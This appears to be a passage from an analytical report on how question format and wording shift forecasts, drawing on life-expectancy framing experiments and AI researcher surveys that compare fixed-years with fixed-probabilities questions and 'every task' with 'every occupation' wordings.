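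In the fixed-values format, people can also answer "50 percent" to mean that they do not know. An analyst cannot distinguish this from a considered judgment that the event is as likely as not. This ambiguity does not arise when the organiser supplies the 50 percent and asks for a date.

For AI, these three habits probably make the format gap smaller. Someone who divides probability evenly, starts from the named year or defaults to 50 percent will usually give a far-off event too high a probability, which brings the even-odds date closer. But among AI researchers the fixed-years format has given later dates than the fixed-probabilities format, so something else must push the fixed-years dates back. Rounding small probabilities down to zero would do this, and so would thinking mainly about the obstacles when asked whether something will happen within ten years.

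### Asking people how long they will live

The question "How long will you live?" resembles a question about when AI will reach some milestone. Both ask for the date of an event that will happen once, neither has an answer that anyone can look up, and people can answer both by giving probabilities for a series of dates. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) used the life-expectancy question to test a change in wording that should have made no difference.

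Payne and colleagues asked 2,300 people in three studies about their own life expectancy. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which funded the work, half gave the probability that they would live to a certain age, and half gave the probability that they would die by that age. Both questions should produce the same curve, since someone with a 40 percent chance of living to 85 has a 60 percent chance of dying by then. But people who answered the "live to" version gave themselves better chances of being alive at ages from 55 to 95, and the average life expectancy implied by their answers was 7.4 to 9.2 years longer than the other group's. The wording also affected how much people wanted an annuity, which pays out for as long as they live.

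In the experiments on intervals and bins, format mainly changed how wide people's ranges were. Here the wording moved the middle of the forecast, as format does in the AI surveys. Payne and colleagues think people construct their beliefs about life expectancy when asked for them. If forecasts of AI work the same way, people asked whether machines will be able to do every job by 2050 would give earlier dates than people asked whether humans will still be better at some jobs in 2050. AI surveys normally ask whether the event will have happened, as the first question does.

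A later paper, *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, showed that the effect of the wording depends on the format. When people gave probabilities for a series of ages, the "die by" wording lowered their estimated life expectancy by six years, much as Payne and colleagues had found. When people gave a single age instead, it raised the estimate by three years. A second study, in which a representative sample of 2,000 Britons each gave one age, also found higher estimates with "die by".

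This reversal makes it harder to correct a forecast for its format. The model in Section 2 gave each format a single shift, S(f), but in the life-expectancy experiments the difference between giving probabilities and giving an age depended on whether the question was about living or dying. A shift measured with one wording may therefore be wrong, even in direction, for another. The parallel with AI is limited because everyone knows that they will die and roughly how long people live, whereas forecasters of AI don't know whether the event in question will happen or roughly when, so wording may influence them more.

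*Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy* (Faro, Tetik and colleagues, 2025) found that a stretch of life felt shorter to people when it was described as "34 more years" than when it was described as lasting "until the age of 84". London Business School, where Faro works, reports that the effect was strong among people in their mid-forties, while younger people were largely unaffected. This is a format-by-group interaction, although the experiments measured how long the time felt, not what people predicted.

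### Expertise, numeracy and practice

Experts might react less to a change of format than other people do, because they know more about the subject. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether knowledge reduces overconfidence by asking 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information-technology (IT) professionals for 90 percent intervals on 40 quantities, half about the university and half about the IT industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences between the groups in age or education could not easily be mistaken for an effect of knowledge.

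When the answer was a percentage, 44 percent of the experts' intervals and 41 percent of the novices' contained the true value. The experts' intervals were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. When the answer was a larger, open-ended quantity, the experts did somewhat better, with 43 percent against the novices' 36 percent. Another group of students, asked to guess the first experiment's results, expected 75 percent of the experts' intervals to contain the truth. McKenzie and colleagues cite a similar result for currency forecasts, in which professionals predicted exchange rates better than knowledgeable amateurs but were just as overconfident in their intervals.

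These results suggest that knowing a subject does little to prevent overconfident intervals. They do not show that format affects experts and novices equally, because everyone answered in the same format. The small-sample theory predicts that if experts recall more relevant cases when they answer, their intervals will be less overconfident and the gap between producing and judging intervals will be smaller for them. But experts may not recall more cases, since someone who knows a hundred may still think of only four while filling in a survey.

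McKenzie and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people predicted stock prices by assigning probabilities to six ranges. Graduate finance students were more overconfident than undergraduates in that format. Together with the results for intervals, this could mean that the effect of expertise depends on the format, but the difference could just as well be due to the different people and questions involved.

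Prims and Moore (2017) faced a similar difficulty when comparing people of different ages in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*. In five studies, people estimated weights from photographs and then assigned probabilities to the scores that another participant might have achieved. Older people were slightly more certain in these answers (a correlation of 0.11 over the first four studies, which had about 1,600 participants). Most of the studies also asked for intervals, such as for the area of an irregular shape, and age made no significant difference to those answers. Prims and Moore conclude that the age difference is strongest when people give probabilities. But the last two studies also asked how likely it was that a person's estimate of the area was nearly right, and age made no significant difference to those probabilities either, so the task may matter more than the format.

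Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, is another possible protection. Prims and Moore cite several earlier studies, including *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (Winman, Juslin and colleagues, 2014), as evidence that less numerate people tend to be more overconfident. Older people gave more answers of 0 or 100 percent, which less numerate people may find easier than a probability in between, but Prims and Moore found no sign that these answers explained the age difference in certainty. AI researchers are presumably more numerate than the public, so the public's answers may contain more round numbers and more misunderstandings, especially in the fixed-probabilities format.

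The effect of question format could also depend on forecasting skill. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, fixed probabilities separated good forecasters from poor ones much more sharply than fixed values did. A comparison between superforecasters and the public could therefore show a larger accuracy gap with fixed probabilities, even if each group had the same members and the same knowledge in both formats. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* found that some people were consistently more overconfident than others in their intervals, among both students and people with other levels of expertise. Selecting forecasters for accuracy is likely to leave out some of the most overconfident.

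The evidence that practice reduces overconfidence is more encouraging than the evidence that knowledge does. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), people who forecast ranges for series of numbers were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback. They learned to judge how noisy each series was rather than simply widening every range. McKenzie and colleagues also describe auditors whose 98 percent intervals contained the true value 93 percent of the time, but these auditors had already received detailed training in probability, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

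Superforecasters have typically had their predictions scored for years, while most AI researchers have not. If practice makes people less sensitive to question format as well as less overconfident, the shift measured among AI researchers would be larger than the shift among superforecasters.

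## Fixed years against fixed probabilities in surveys of AI researchers

Four surveys have split AI researchers between the two date formats: the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, and a 2019 survey by another team that included two of the 2016 organisers. In each survey, the people given fixed years put human-level AI further into the future than the people given fixed probabilities. In 2023, the average forecast reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI after 34 years among the 837 people given fixed years, and after 17 years among the 875 given fixed probabilities.

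### The questions and the size of the gap

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019. They asked one group "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years? 20 years? 50 years?" They asked the other group "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" and then the same for 50 and 90 percent. Each person in both groups typed three numbers. HLMI here stood for *human-level* machine intelligence, which meant machines that could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This was a lower bar than the "high-level" machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys.

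| Survey | Answers about HLMI | Years named in the fixed-years format | Even-odds date with fixed probabilities, compared with fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 10, 20, 40 | about 29% closer |
| 2019 | 289 | 10, 20, 50 | about 43% closer |
| 2022 | 461 | 10, 20, 40 | closer |
| 2023 | 1,712 | 10, 20, 40 | 50% closer |

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report that their 2016 survey asked about 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. Later papers give the intervals as 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 years for the other questions. The answers that Zhang and colleagues tabulated fit the later account.

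The percentages for 2016 and 2019 come from regressions on the logarithm of each person's even-odds date that controlled for citations, gender and where people had studied. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2019 dates as 57 percent shorter in the fixed-probabilities format. They seem to have taken this figure directly from a coefficient of −0.57, but on a logarithmic scale that coefficient means the dates were 57 percent as long, or 43 percent shorter.

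Neither regression is strong evidence by itself. The 2016 effect was barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.044), and Zhang and colleagues warn that none of the effects in their regressions would remain significant after correcting for the number of variables tested. The 2023 survey is much more convincing, because a twofold difference between random groups of more than 800 people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

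The gap between the formats is as large as some differences between groups that researchers have found worth explaining. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia gave dates eleven years earlier than everyone else's, which is less than the seventeen-year gap between the formats. In 2016, one difference between groups was much larger than the format's effect. With format held constant, people who had studied in North America gave dates nearly three times as far away as people who had studied in Asia did, whereas the fixed-years format made dates only about 1.4 times as far away.

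Forecasts also moved earlier between the two most recent surveys, whichever 2023 format is used. Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, is shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years, which combined both formats.

### One format per person

Each respondent answered in only one format, so the average gap could mean that most people would give moderately different dates in the other format, or that a minority would give very different ones.

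Zhang and colleagues recontacted people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them across the two surveys. Each answered in the same format both times, so their answers can't show the effect of switching formats. They do show that a trend can depend on the format. Among the 22 people in the fixed-years format, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2019, and the fall across all three horizons was significant (p = 0.026). Among the 27 people in the fixed-probabilities format, the median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI went from 47 years away to 40, with no significant change overall (p = 0.86).

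Someone who saw only the fixed-years answers would have reported that AI researchers were becoming more sceptical, while someone who saw only the fixed-probabilities answers would have reported no change. The groups are so small that the two trends may not differ, since a result can easily be significant in one group and not in the other by chance. Still, the apparent difference is a reason to doubt that the effect of format stays the same size from one survey to the next, and reading a trend from a mixture of formats requires that assumption.

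### The spread of answers for one occupation

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues saw the effect in pilot studies and in all their prediction questions, not only those about human-level AI. Grace and colleagues found systematically later dates in the fixed-years format in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, and several occupations. Each person forecast four of the tasks, so each task received about 250 answers, split between the formats.

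Adamczewski plotted all the 2023 answers about when machines could do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than people. In the fixed-probabilities format, 85 percent of respondents gave 2043 or earlier as the year by which this was 50 percent likely. In the fixed-years format, the median probability for 2043 was only 50 percent. The gap was as wide at later dates. The median fixed-years probability for 2073 was 90 percent, but more than 85 percent of fixed-probabilities respondents put their 90 percent date well before 2073.

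If the two halves held the same beliefs and everyone answered consistently, the same share of each would have given at least even odds by 2043. The share was about 85 percent in the fixed-probabilities half and probably between 50 and 60 percent in the fixed-years half, depending on how many people answered exactly 50. So perhaps a quarter to a third of respondents would have given at least even odds in the first format and less than even odds in the second, which means the average gap does not come from a few confused respondents. Others could have shifted without crossing that line.

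People given the same format also disagreed widely. For 2043, the middle half of the fixed-years answers ran from 30 to 90 percent, and the middle 70 percent from 10 to 98 percent. The answers were also skewed, with a long tail of very late dates in the fixed-probabilities format and more than a quarter of people giving a probability of 100 percent for 2073 in the fixed-years format.

Zhang and colleagues tabulated the 2016 answers by format, and for some milestones the format made little difference. The median respondent in each format gave a 50 percent chance that AI would beat professional game testers at all Atari games within ten years. For transcribing speech, the fixed-years answers were more optimistic, with a median of 70 percent within ten years against 50 percent in the fixed-probabilities format. Only 10 to 29 people answered each of these questions in each format, so some exceptions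 would appear by chance even if the effect were universal.

### Do the named years pull the answers?

Anchoring is a plausible explanation. A person who expects machines to fold laundry in about five years, and is then asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, may start to think on that scale and put the event later than they otherwise would.

In the 2016 survey, the fixed-years questions about narrow milestones used 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019 they used 1, 5 and 10, so ten years went from the nearest date to the most distant. This change provides a rough test of whether people judge ten years partly by its place in the list. If they do, they should have given higher probabilities for it in 2019. The fixed-probabilities questions used the same three probabilities both times.

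The table shows five milestones for which the fixed-probabilities date came no closer between the surveys. All figures are medians from Zhang and colleagues' published tables.

| Milestone | Even-odds date, fixed probabilities, 2016 | Same, 2019 | Chance within 10 years, fixed years, 2016 | Same, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 years | 10 years | 55% | 80% |
| Recognise an object after seeing one image of it | 8 years | 10 years | 25% | 60% |
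| Write simple Python code | 10 years | 10 years | 50% | 70% |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 4.5 years | 5 years | 50% | 98% |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | 10 years | 12.5 years | 20% | 40% |

Respondents given fixed probabilities had become no more optimistic, but the ten-year probability rose for every milestone among those given fixed years. By 2019, the gap between the formats had reversed for some milestones. For laundry, the median answer was a 50 percent chance at ten years with fixed probabilities and an 80 percent chance with fixed years.

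This comparison was not randomized. The two sets of years came from surveys three years apart with different respondents, and most of the medians rest on fewer than 25 people. The 2019 survey also asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", whereas the 2016 survey asked when it would be feasible. That change should have pushed the dates later in both formats, so it can't explain why the fixed-years answers moved earlier. A survey that randomly varied the named years would probably find an effect, at least for milestones that people expect within a decade or so.

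Anchoring explains answers about distant events less well, because there it should make the fixed-years dates earlier, not later. Among the matched respondents in 2016, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 47 years away with fixed probabilities, but the median respondent with fixed years gave only a 22 percent chance within 40 years.

### Reluctance, doubt and misreading

People may also dislike saying "90 percent" about the future. They would then enter probabilities that are too low in the fixed-years format, whereas in the fixed-probabilities format the organiser supplies the 90 percent and they only choose a date. But respondents did not seem reluctant to give high numbers when they thought an event likely. Over a quarter of them gave retail sales a 100 percent chance of automation by 2073, and for most of the 2016 milestones the median probability at 50 years was 90 percent or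 more.

The gap also appears at low probabilities, where reluctance to say 90 percent can't explain it. In the raw 2023 medians for HLMI, the fixed-years date is twice as far away as the fixed-probabilities date at both 10 and 50 percent. When the 2016 survey asked how long it would be until AI had a 10 percent chance of being able to write a bestselling novel, the median answer was ten years. When it asked for the chance within ten years, the median answer was 1 percent. Many people apparently round a small chance down to almost nothing if they have to produce the number themselves. The fixed-probabilities format prevents this by asking everyone for the date at which the event has a 10 percent chance.

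The fixed-probabilities format also makes it awkward to express doubt that the event will ever happen. Someone who gives HLMI a 60 percent chance of ever arriving can enter 60 for the last year in the fixed-years format. In the fixed-probabilities format, they have no date to give for 90 percent and have to type "never" or something like it. Hardly anyone did. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the mean 90 percent date for HLMI is about 457,000 years away, which is what four answers of "never" among 875 would produce if each counted as 100 million years. Either almost nobody had serious doubts, or some people who did wrote down a date anyway. Such doubts could move the 90 percent date a good deal, but they are unlikely to explain a doubling of the 10 percent date or the gap for shop work, which few respondents seem to have thought machines could never do.

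Some people misread the fixed-years questions in a way that would make their forecasts look late. Asked for the chance of an event within 10, 20 and 50 years, they split 100 percent across the three dates, as though each covered a separate period. Someone who answers 20, 30 and 50 in this sense believes that the event has a 50 percent chance of happening within 20 years and is certain within 50, but the organisers would read the answers as a 50 percent chance within 50 years. Grace and colleagues removed sets of answers that summed to 100 if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere, which is a clear sign of the mistake, but this would have missed people whose numbers always rose. The misreading can't be the main cause of the gap between the two formats, since typical answers for the nearer milestones sum to far more than 100, but it would widen the gap.

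The fixed-probabilities format has its own problems. Some people typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and the organisers converted these answers. The question that respondents skipped most often in 2023 also used this format. It asked when machines could replace AI researchers, and about 90 percent of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96 percent across questions.

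No single explanation covers all the evidence. The years named in the question seem to affect forecasts of near milestones, while the rounding of small probabilities better fits the evidence on distant ones.

### Putting both formats on one curve

Grace and colleagues combine the two formats by fitting a gamma curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. Two numbers determine each curve: its shape, k, and its scale, θ. The fitting program picks the k and θ that minimise

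Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ; k, θ))²

where pᵢ is the person's probability for year tᵢ and F is the height of the curve at that year.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. Ana, the invented researcher with the laundry robot, gave 10 percent at 5 years, 50 percent at 15 and 90 percent at 40. A gamma curve that matches her first two points reaches 90 percent at about 34 years, so any gamma curve misstates at least one of her answers. Adamczewski found that in about the worst 15 percent of fits, the curve matched two points and more or less ignored the third, which was always the 10 or the 90 percent point. One respondent gave the event a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in 10 to one in 5,000.

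This happens because the formula penalises a gap of five percentage points equally anywhere on the scale. Adamczewski tried measuring error with log loss, which penalises such gaps much more heavily near 0 and 100 percent, and also tried a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. Individual fits improved, but neither change moved the combined forecast much. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, though Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the effect was so small.

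Another problem with the fixed-years format is that some answers fit many different curves. In the 2023 question about full automation of labor, at least 15 percent of the people given this format put the probability at zero for all three years, including 50 years from now. Any curve that stays near zero until year 50 fits those answers perfectly, whether it rises in the next decade or the next millennium, so the fitting program determines the date each of these people contributes after year 50. The combined 50 percent date for this question is 93 years away, so these arbitrary parts of the curves directly affect it.

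Coding "never" as 100 million years has little effect on the combined forecast. Because the analysts average probabilities, a person who answers "never" adds roughly zero at every year of interest, and so lowers the combined curve by that person's share of the group. Four people in 875 lower it by less than half a percentage point. Grace and colleagues report that their results did not depend on the exact number. For the 2022 data, they had instead coded "never" as the latest date that any other respondent gave.

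How the analyst combines respondents' forecasts does matter. Adamczewski compared the mean of the probabilities at each year with their median. The median curve starts lower, because a minority of very confident people raises the mean in the early years, and ends higher, because a minority of sceptics lowers the mean later. For full automation of labor, respondents' probabilities split into two groups by the end of the century, one near zero and one near 100 percent, so the mean represents almost nobody's view. The mean curve for that question does not reach 80 percent until 2843. Adamczewski's preferred curve, which uses medians and pools the questions about tasks and occupations, reaches 80 percent in 2103. Yet Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether the analyst combines probabilities or years.

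The method makes less difference to the 50 percent date of HLMI. Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve from the median of everyone's k and the median of everyone's θ. This gives 2058 for the 2016 answers, while the original method gave 2061. None of these methods created the gap between the formats, because the raw HLMI medians already differ by the same factor of two.

### Which format has been nearer the truth

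Grace, Salvatier and colleagues point out that recent surveys of AI experts had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had used fixed years. Zhang and colleagues ask for research into why the two formats produce different answers and which format is most accurate and best calibrated.

Their tables allow a limited comparison of each format's forecasts with the actual dates. By 2022 they counted two of the 2016 milestones as reached. A program called Pluribus beat top poker players in July 2019, and another, Agent57, passed the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. They compared these dates with forecasts that combined the formats, but the tables also give the median for each format.

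The fixed-probabilities group forecast poker very well in 2016. Its median date for even odds was three years away, almost exactly when Pluribus won, and its median date for a 90 percent chance was five and a half years away. The fixed-years group gave a 70 percent chance within ten years, which was right but much less confident. For Atari in 2016, both groups gave even odds at ten years, which was too cautious, since the milestone was reached in under four. In 2019, about half a year before Atari was solved, the median respondent given fixed probabilities put a 10 percent chance at two years and an even chance at four. The median respondent given fixed years did a little better, with 10 percent within one year and 80 percent within five. Each format did better once and they tied once, in groups of 15 to 21 people.

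More of the 2016 answers can now be scored, because the first of the fixed years, ten years after the survey, arrived in mid-2026. One milestone was writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. The median respondent given fixed probabilities expected a 50 percent chance of this by 2023, while the median respondent given fixed years put the chance at only 25 percent by 2026. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2022 that language models might already be able to do it, though they knew of no formal test, and few people would dispute it now. The fixed-probabilities group was therefore closer to the truth on this milestone.

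The earlier dates were not always more accurate. In 2016, researchers asked with fixed probabilities gave a median of four years for AI to have an even chance of beating the best human players at Angry Birds, but no AI had done so by early 2022. Across all the 2016 milestones, the combined forecasts implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were. That difference is well within chance, and the comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, who had estimated when a milestone would be feasible, not when someone would choose to pursue it. Still, the result does not support the idea that the fixed-years format, which produced later dates, was generally too late.

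Whether HLMI arrives by 2043 will be only weak evidence about which format produces more accurate forecasts. The median respondent given fixed probabilities put a 50 percent chance on HLMI by 2043, and the median respondent given fixed years put 30 percent. If HLMI arrives by then, the first group will have given the actual outcome about 1.7 times as much probability as the second, and if it doesn't, the second will have given it 1.4 times as much as the first. Scoring the dozens of narrower milestones separately for each format would provide far more evidence.

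## All tasks against all occupations

In the 2023 survey, asking about all occupations instead of all tasks changed the forecasts more than changing the date format did. The forecasts reached even odds in 24 years for tasks and 93 years for occupations. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the organisers wanted forecasts of "something like human-level AI" and asked for them in several ways so that the quirks of one wording would not decide the result. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues described the occupations version as "logically similar" to the tasks version, with more emphasis on employment.

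### The two questions side by side

Respondents in the tasks group read that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupations group read that an occupation becomes "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Several questions later, they read that full automation of labor occurs "when all occupations are fully automatable". In explaining this, the organisers referred to the work of an occupation as "the task" that machines could do, so their definition treats an occupation as a task.

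Both groups were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains these differences between the two versions:

| | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
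| Assumption about science | It continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Forecasts requested just before | None | Truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then a job the respondent thinks will be among the last |
| Numbers the respondent has already entered | 0 | 15 |
| Verb in the fixed-years format | How likely is it that HLMI "exists" | How likely is it that full automation "will happen" |
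| Years named in the fixed-years format | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20, 50 |
| Label in the fixed-probabilities format | "10% probability" | "Small chance (10%)" |

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows the same wording in the same order, so these features have varied together since the first survey. AI Impacts made some changes to the question order in 2023, but Grace and colleagues confirm that the occupations group still forecast particular jobs first and still did not receive the instruction about science.

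### The gap in three surveys

The table shows the combined forecasts from each survey, with both formats pooled.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Answers | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 259 | 2036 | 2138 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 461 | 2050 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

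The 2016 counts include answers that the organisers would have removed in later surveys. Some accounts of the 2016 survey give 2136 for FAOL, apparently because Grace, Salvatier and colleagues rounded 122 years to 120 in their abstract.

The gap between the even-odds dates for HLMI and FAOL was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Although the gap was smallest in 2023, the wait for FAOL, counted from the survey year, was 3.9 times as long as the wait for HLMI, up from 2.7 times in 2016.

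The FAOL date also changed more between surveys. From 2016 to 2022 it moved 26 years later while the HLMI date barely changed, and in 2023 it moved 48 years earlier while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Part of this instability comes from smaller samples, and part from analysts having to extend many people's curves far beyond the last year in the question. But the extension cannot explain the gap between the two dates, because FAOL was already more than twice as far away as HLMI at the 10 percent point, which lies within 30 years in every survey.

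### Why the dates should coincide

Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising because HLMI seems to imply FAOL. Their reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one large and complex task.
2. When HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
3. Machines that can do every task in an occupation better and more cheaply can do the occupation better and more cheaply.
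4. So when HLMI exists, every occupation is fully automatable, which is the definition of FAOL.

If the argument is sound, FAOL cannot come after HLMI, so a consistent forecaster has to give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI of arriving by any given year.

The two dates coincide only if automating every occupation also means automating every task. It might not, because there may be tasks that nobody does for a living, and a machine could be better at a job overall while being worse at one part of it. HLMI would then come later than FAOL, which is how AI Impacts treats it. Researchers put HLMI decades earlier, so a gap between automating every occupation and automating every task would only make their answers harder to explain.

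### Is an occupation more than its tasks?

One objection to the first step is that a job may include work that some forecasters don't count as tasks. A shop manager stocks shelves, schedules shifts and answers complaints, but also decides which of these to do next, coordinates other people and takes responsibility when something goes wrong. A forecaster who counts only well-specified pieces of work as tasks could expect machines to do all the manager's tasks long before they could do the job.

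Defenders of the argument can reply that deciding what to do next and coordinating a team are also tasks. This works if "task" covers everything a worker does. The organisers meant the word broadly but did not say so in the question. Responsibility is a harder case. If customers want a human manager so that they have someone to blame, both groups should have ignored that preference, because it is an advantage of being human. But customers may instead want a manager who reliably notices and fixes mistakes, which machines could in principle do too.

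Respondents may also answer the two questions differently because they count physical work as part of occupations but not of tasks. The name "high-level machine intelligence" could encourage this reading. Grace and colleagues suggested this explanation in the preprint of their paper, based on their experience of testing the questions, but the journal version leaves it out.

The 2016 answers about particular jobs allow a partial check. These are the raw medians that AI Impacts published, sorted from the earliest date to the latest:

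| Event | Years until a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) | Chance within 20 years (fixed years) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| **Every task (HLMI)** | **40** | **10%** |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| **Every occupation (FAOL)** | **90** | **0.01%** |
| A job among the last to be automated | 100 | 0% |

Respondents expected the AI researcher's job to take longer to automate than a surgeon's or a truck driver's, even though it is mostly desk work. They also put it later than HLMI, although machines that could do every task could do AI research. Physical work can't be the whole explanation, because the AI researcher would then be near the top of the table. People in the 2023 survey also named many desk jobs as among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues sorted these answers by type, and the largest category was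 computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49.

The twenty-year probabilities for HLMI and FAOL are 10 percent and 0.01 percent. AI Impacts notes that these differ by a factor of a thousand, but a gap of about ten percentage points is a safer description, because someone who types 0.01 may only mean "practically zero".

### Picturing "every task"

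Respondents may have read "every task" as "the sort of tasks I can think of". They would then have forecast when machines will master a typical list of tasks, which would happen much sooner than mastering all of them. This reading fits the 2016 results, in which HLMI came before AI researcher, a job made up of tasks. In 2023, HLMI again came before AI researcher and, unlike in 2016, before surgeon. It also came before one of the survey's 39 narrow tasks, solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, which was forecast to be 27 years away, compared with 24 for HLMI. The mathematics result is not a strict contradiction, because machines could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved.

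The small-sample theory of Hansson and colleagues helps explain why such a reading would make the date too early. The date for "every task" is the date for the hardest task. Someone who recalls five tasks will usually miss the hardest one, so their date will be for an easier task. A small sample could shift the date for a single event in either direction, but it nearly always makes the date for "every task" earlier.

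Respondents would have had to think of the examples themselves, at least in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, because the HLMI question came in the first of seven parts and the narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, came in the fifth. The easy tasks on the organisers' list therefore cannot have shaped the answers in those years. They could have done so in 2023 if the changes in order moved them ahead of the HLMI question.

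### Naming the hardest job

Before the FAOL question, the occupations group had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and give its dates, which helped them think of hard cases. In the 2016 table, the median dates are similar, at 100 years for that job and 90 for FAOL. The two dates also moved by similar amounts between 2022 and 2023. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the average even-odds date (after trimming extreme answers) came about 32 years closer for the last job and 38 years closer for FAOL, but only 12 years closer for HLMI. Many people may have answered the FAOL question with the date they had just given for the hardest job.

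Repeating it would be reasonable, because all occupations are automatable only once the last one is. If that explains the later date, the extra questions corrected an error that the tasks group still made, and the date reflects more careful thought. But the questions could also have made people's estimates too late. People may give a vivid obstacle too much weight, and someone who has entered 10, 30, 50 and 100 years for a series of jobs may feel they should enter another large number for "all occupations".

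Naming the hardest job cannot explain the whole gap. Respondents forecast the four listed occupations before naming one of their own, and their forecast for AI researcher was already later than the forecast for HLMI. Unless many of them read ahead, something else had made the occupations group more cautious.

### Disruption and adoption

Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue undisrupted. If the occupations group allowed for wars or collapses that would hold up research, their dates should be later. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 answers, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7 percent for HLMI (all tasks) and 12.3 percent for FAOL (all occupations). As a rough calculation, suppose that both groups held the same view of an undisrupted future, and that a disruption would prevent automation altogether. To explain the gap, the occupations group would have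 had to expect a disastrous interruption of science within 20 years with a probability of about 65 percent (1 − 12.3/34.7).

Few researchers are likely to believe a research-stopping disruption is probable enough to explain the gap. In 2016, the occupations group, which also had no instruction about science, gave truck driving a 75 percent chance of being automatable within the same 20 years. To produce the same gap, a milder disruption that only slowed research would have to be even more likely. The instruction may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

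The other possibility Grace and colleagues raised in the preprint is that some people forecast when machines *will* do all the jobs, which could be much later than when machines could do them. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, and the fixed-years question asked whether it "will happen". However, the organisers told the occupations group at the start to think about feasibility and reminded them when they named the last job, whereas the tasks group saw the instruction only once. It is unknown how many people followed the instruction.

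### What the design can settle

The organisers assigned questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions. But they randomised whole blocks of questions, so the experiment measures the combined effect of everything in the comparison table above. Repeating it in 2022 and 2023 made it more certain that the gap exists but did not show which feature was responsible. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap".

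The surveys also estimated the time to human-level AI in a third way, by asking people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, then extrapolating. In 2023, the median area was 19 years from human level at a constant rate of progress, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date. The question was about human-level ability "at the tasks studied in this area", so it used the word "task" as the HLMI question did, and AI could match people in most research areas while still being unable to perform some occupations.

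Existing data could narrow the explanations a little. The AI Impacts printout shows that a random portion of respondents could comment on how they interpreted the question, and another portion could list the considerations behind their answers. An analyst could check these responses for mentions of robots, responsibility or adoption. The anonymised 2023 data are public, so an analyst could also count how many people gave identical dates for the last job and for FAOL.

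Isolating the cause would take a new experiment that varies the features separately:

- **The noun.** Half the respondents forecast "every task" and half "every occupation", in otherwise identical sentences.
- **The assumption about science.** Half of each group receives the instruction that science continues undisrupted.
- **The questions that come first.** A third of the respondents start with the main question, a third first forecast the four occupations, and a third forecast the four occupations and also name a last job.

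Combining these gives twelve versions. The organisers would use the same verbs, labels and years in all of them, and split each version evenly between the two date formats. With the roughly 2,500 people who answered one of the two questions in 2023, each version would get about 200 answers. The comparison of nouns would still use the whole sample, with about 1,250 people for each noun, because the other features would be balanced between the two groups.

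If the gap comes from naming the hardest job, asking people to name that job before the "every task" question should make their forecasts decades later. If it comes from the choice between "task" and "occupation", it should persist whichever questions come first. Both could also contribute, for instance if the earlier questions affect only people who think of tasks as small, well-defined pieces of work.

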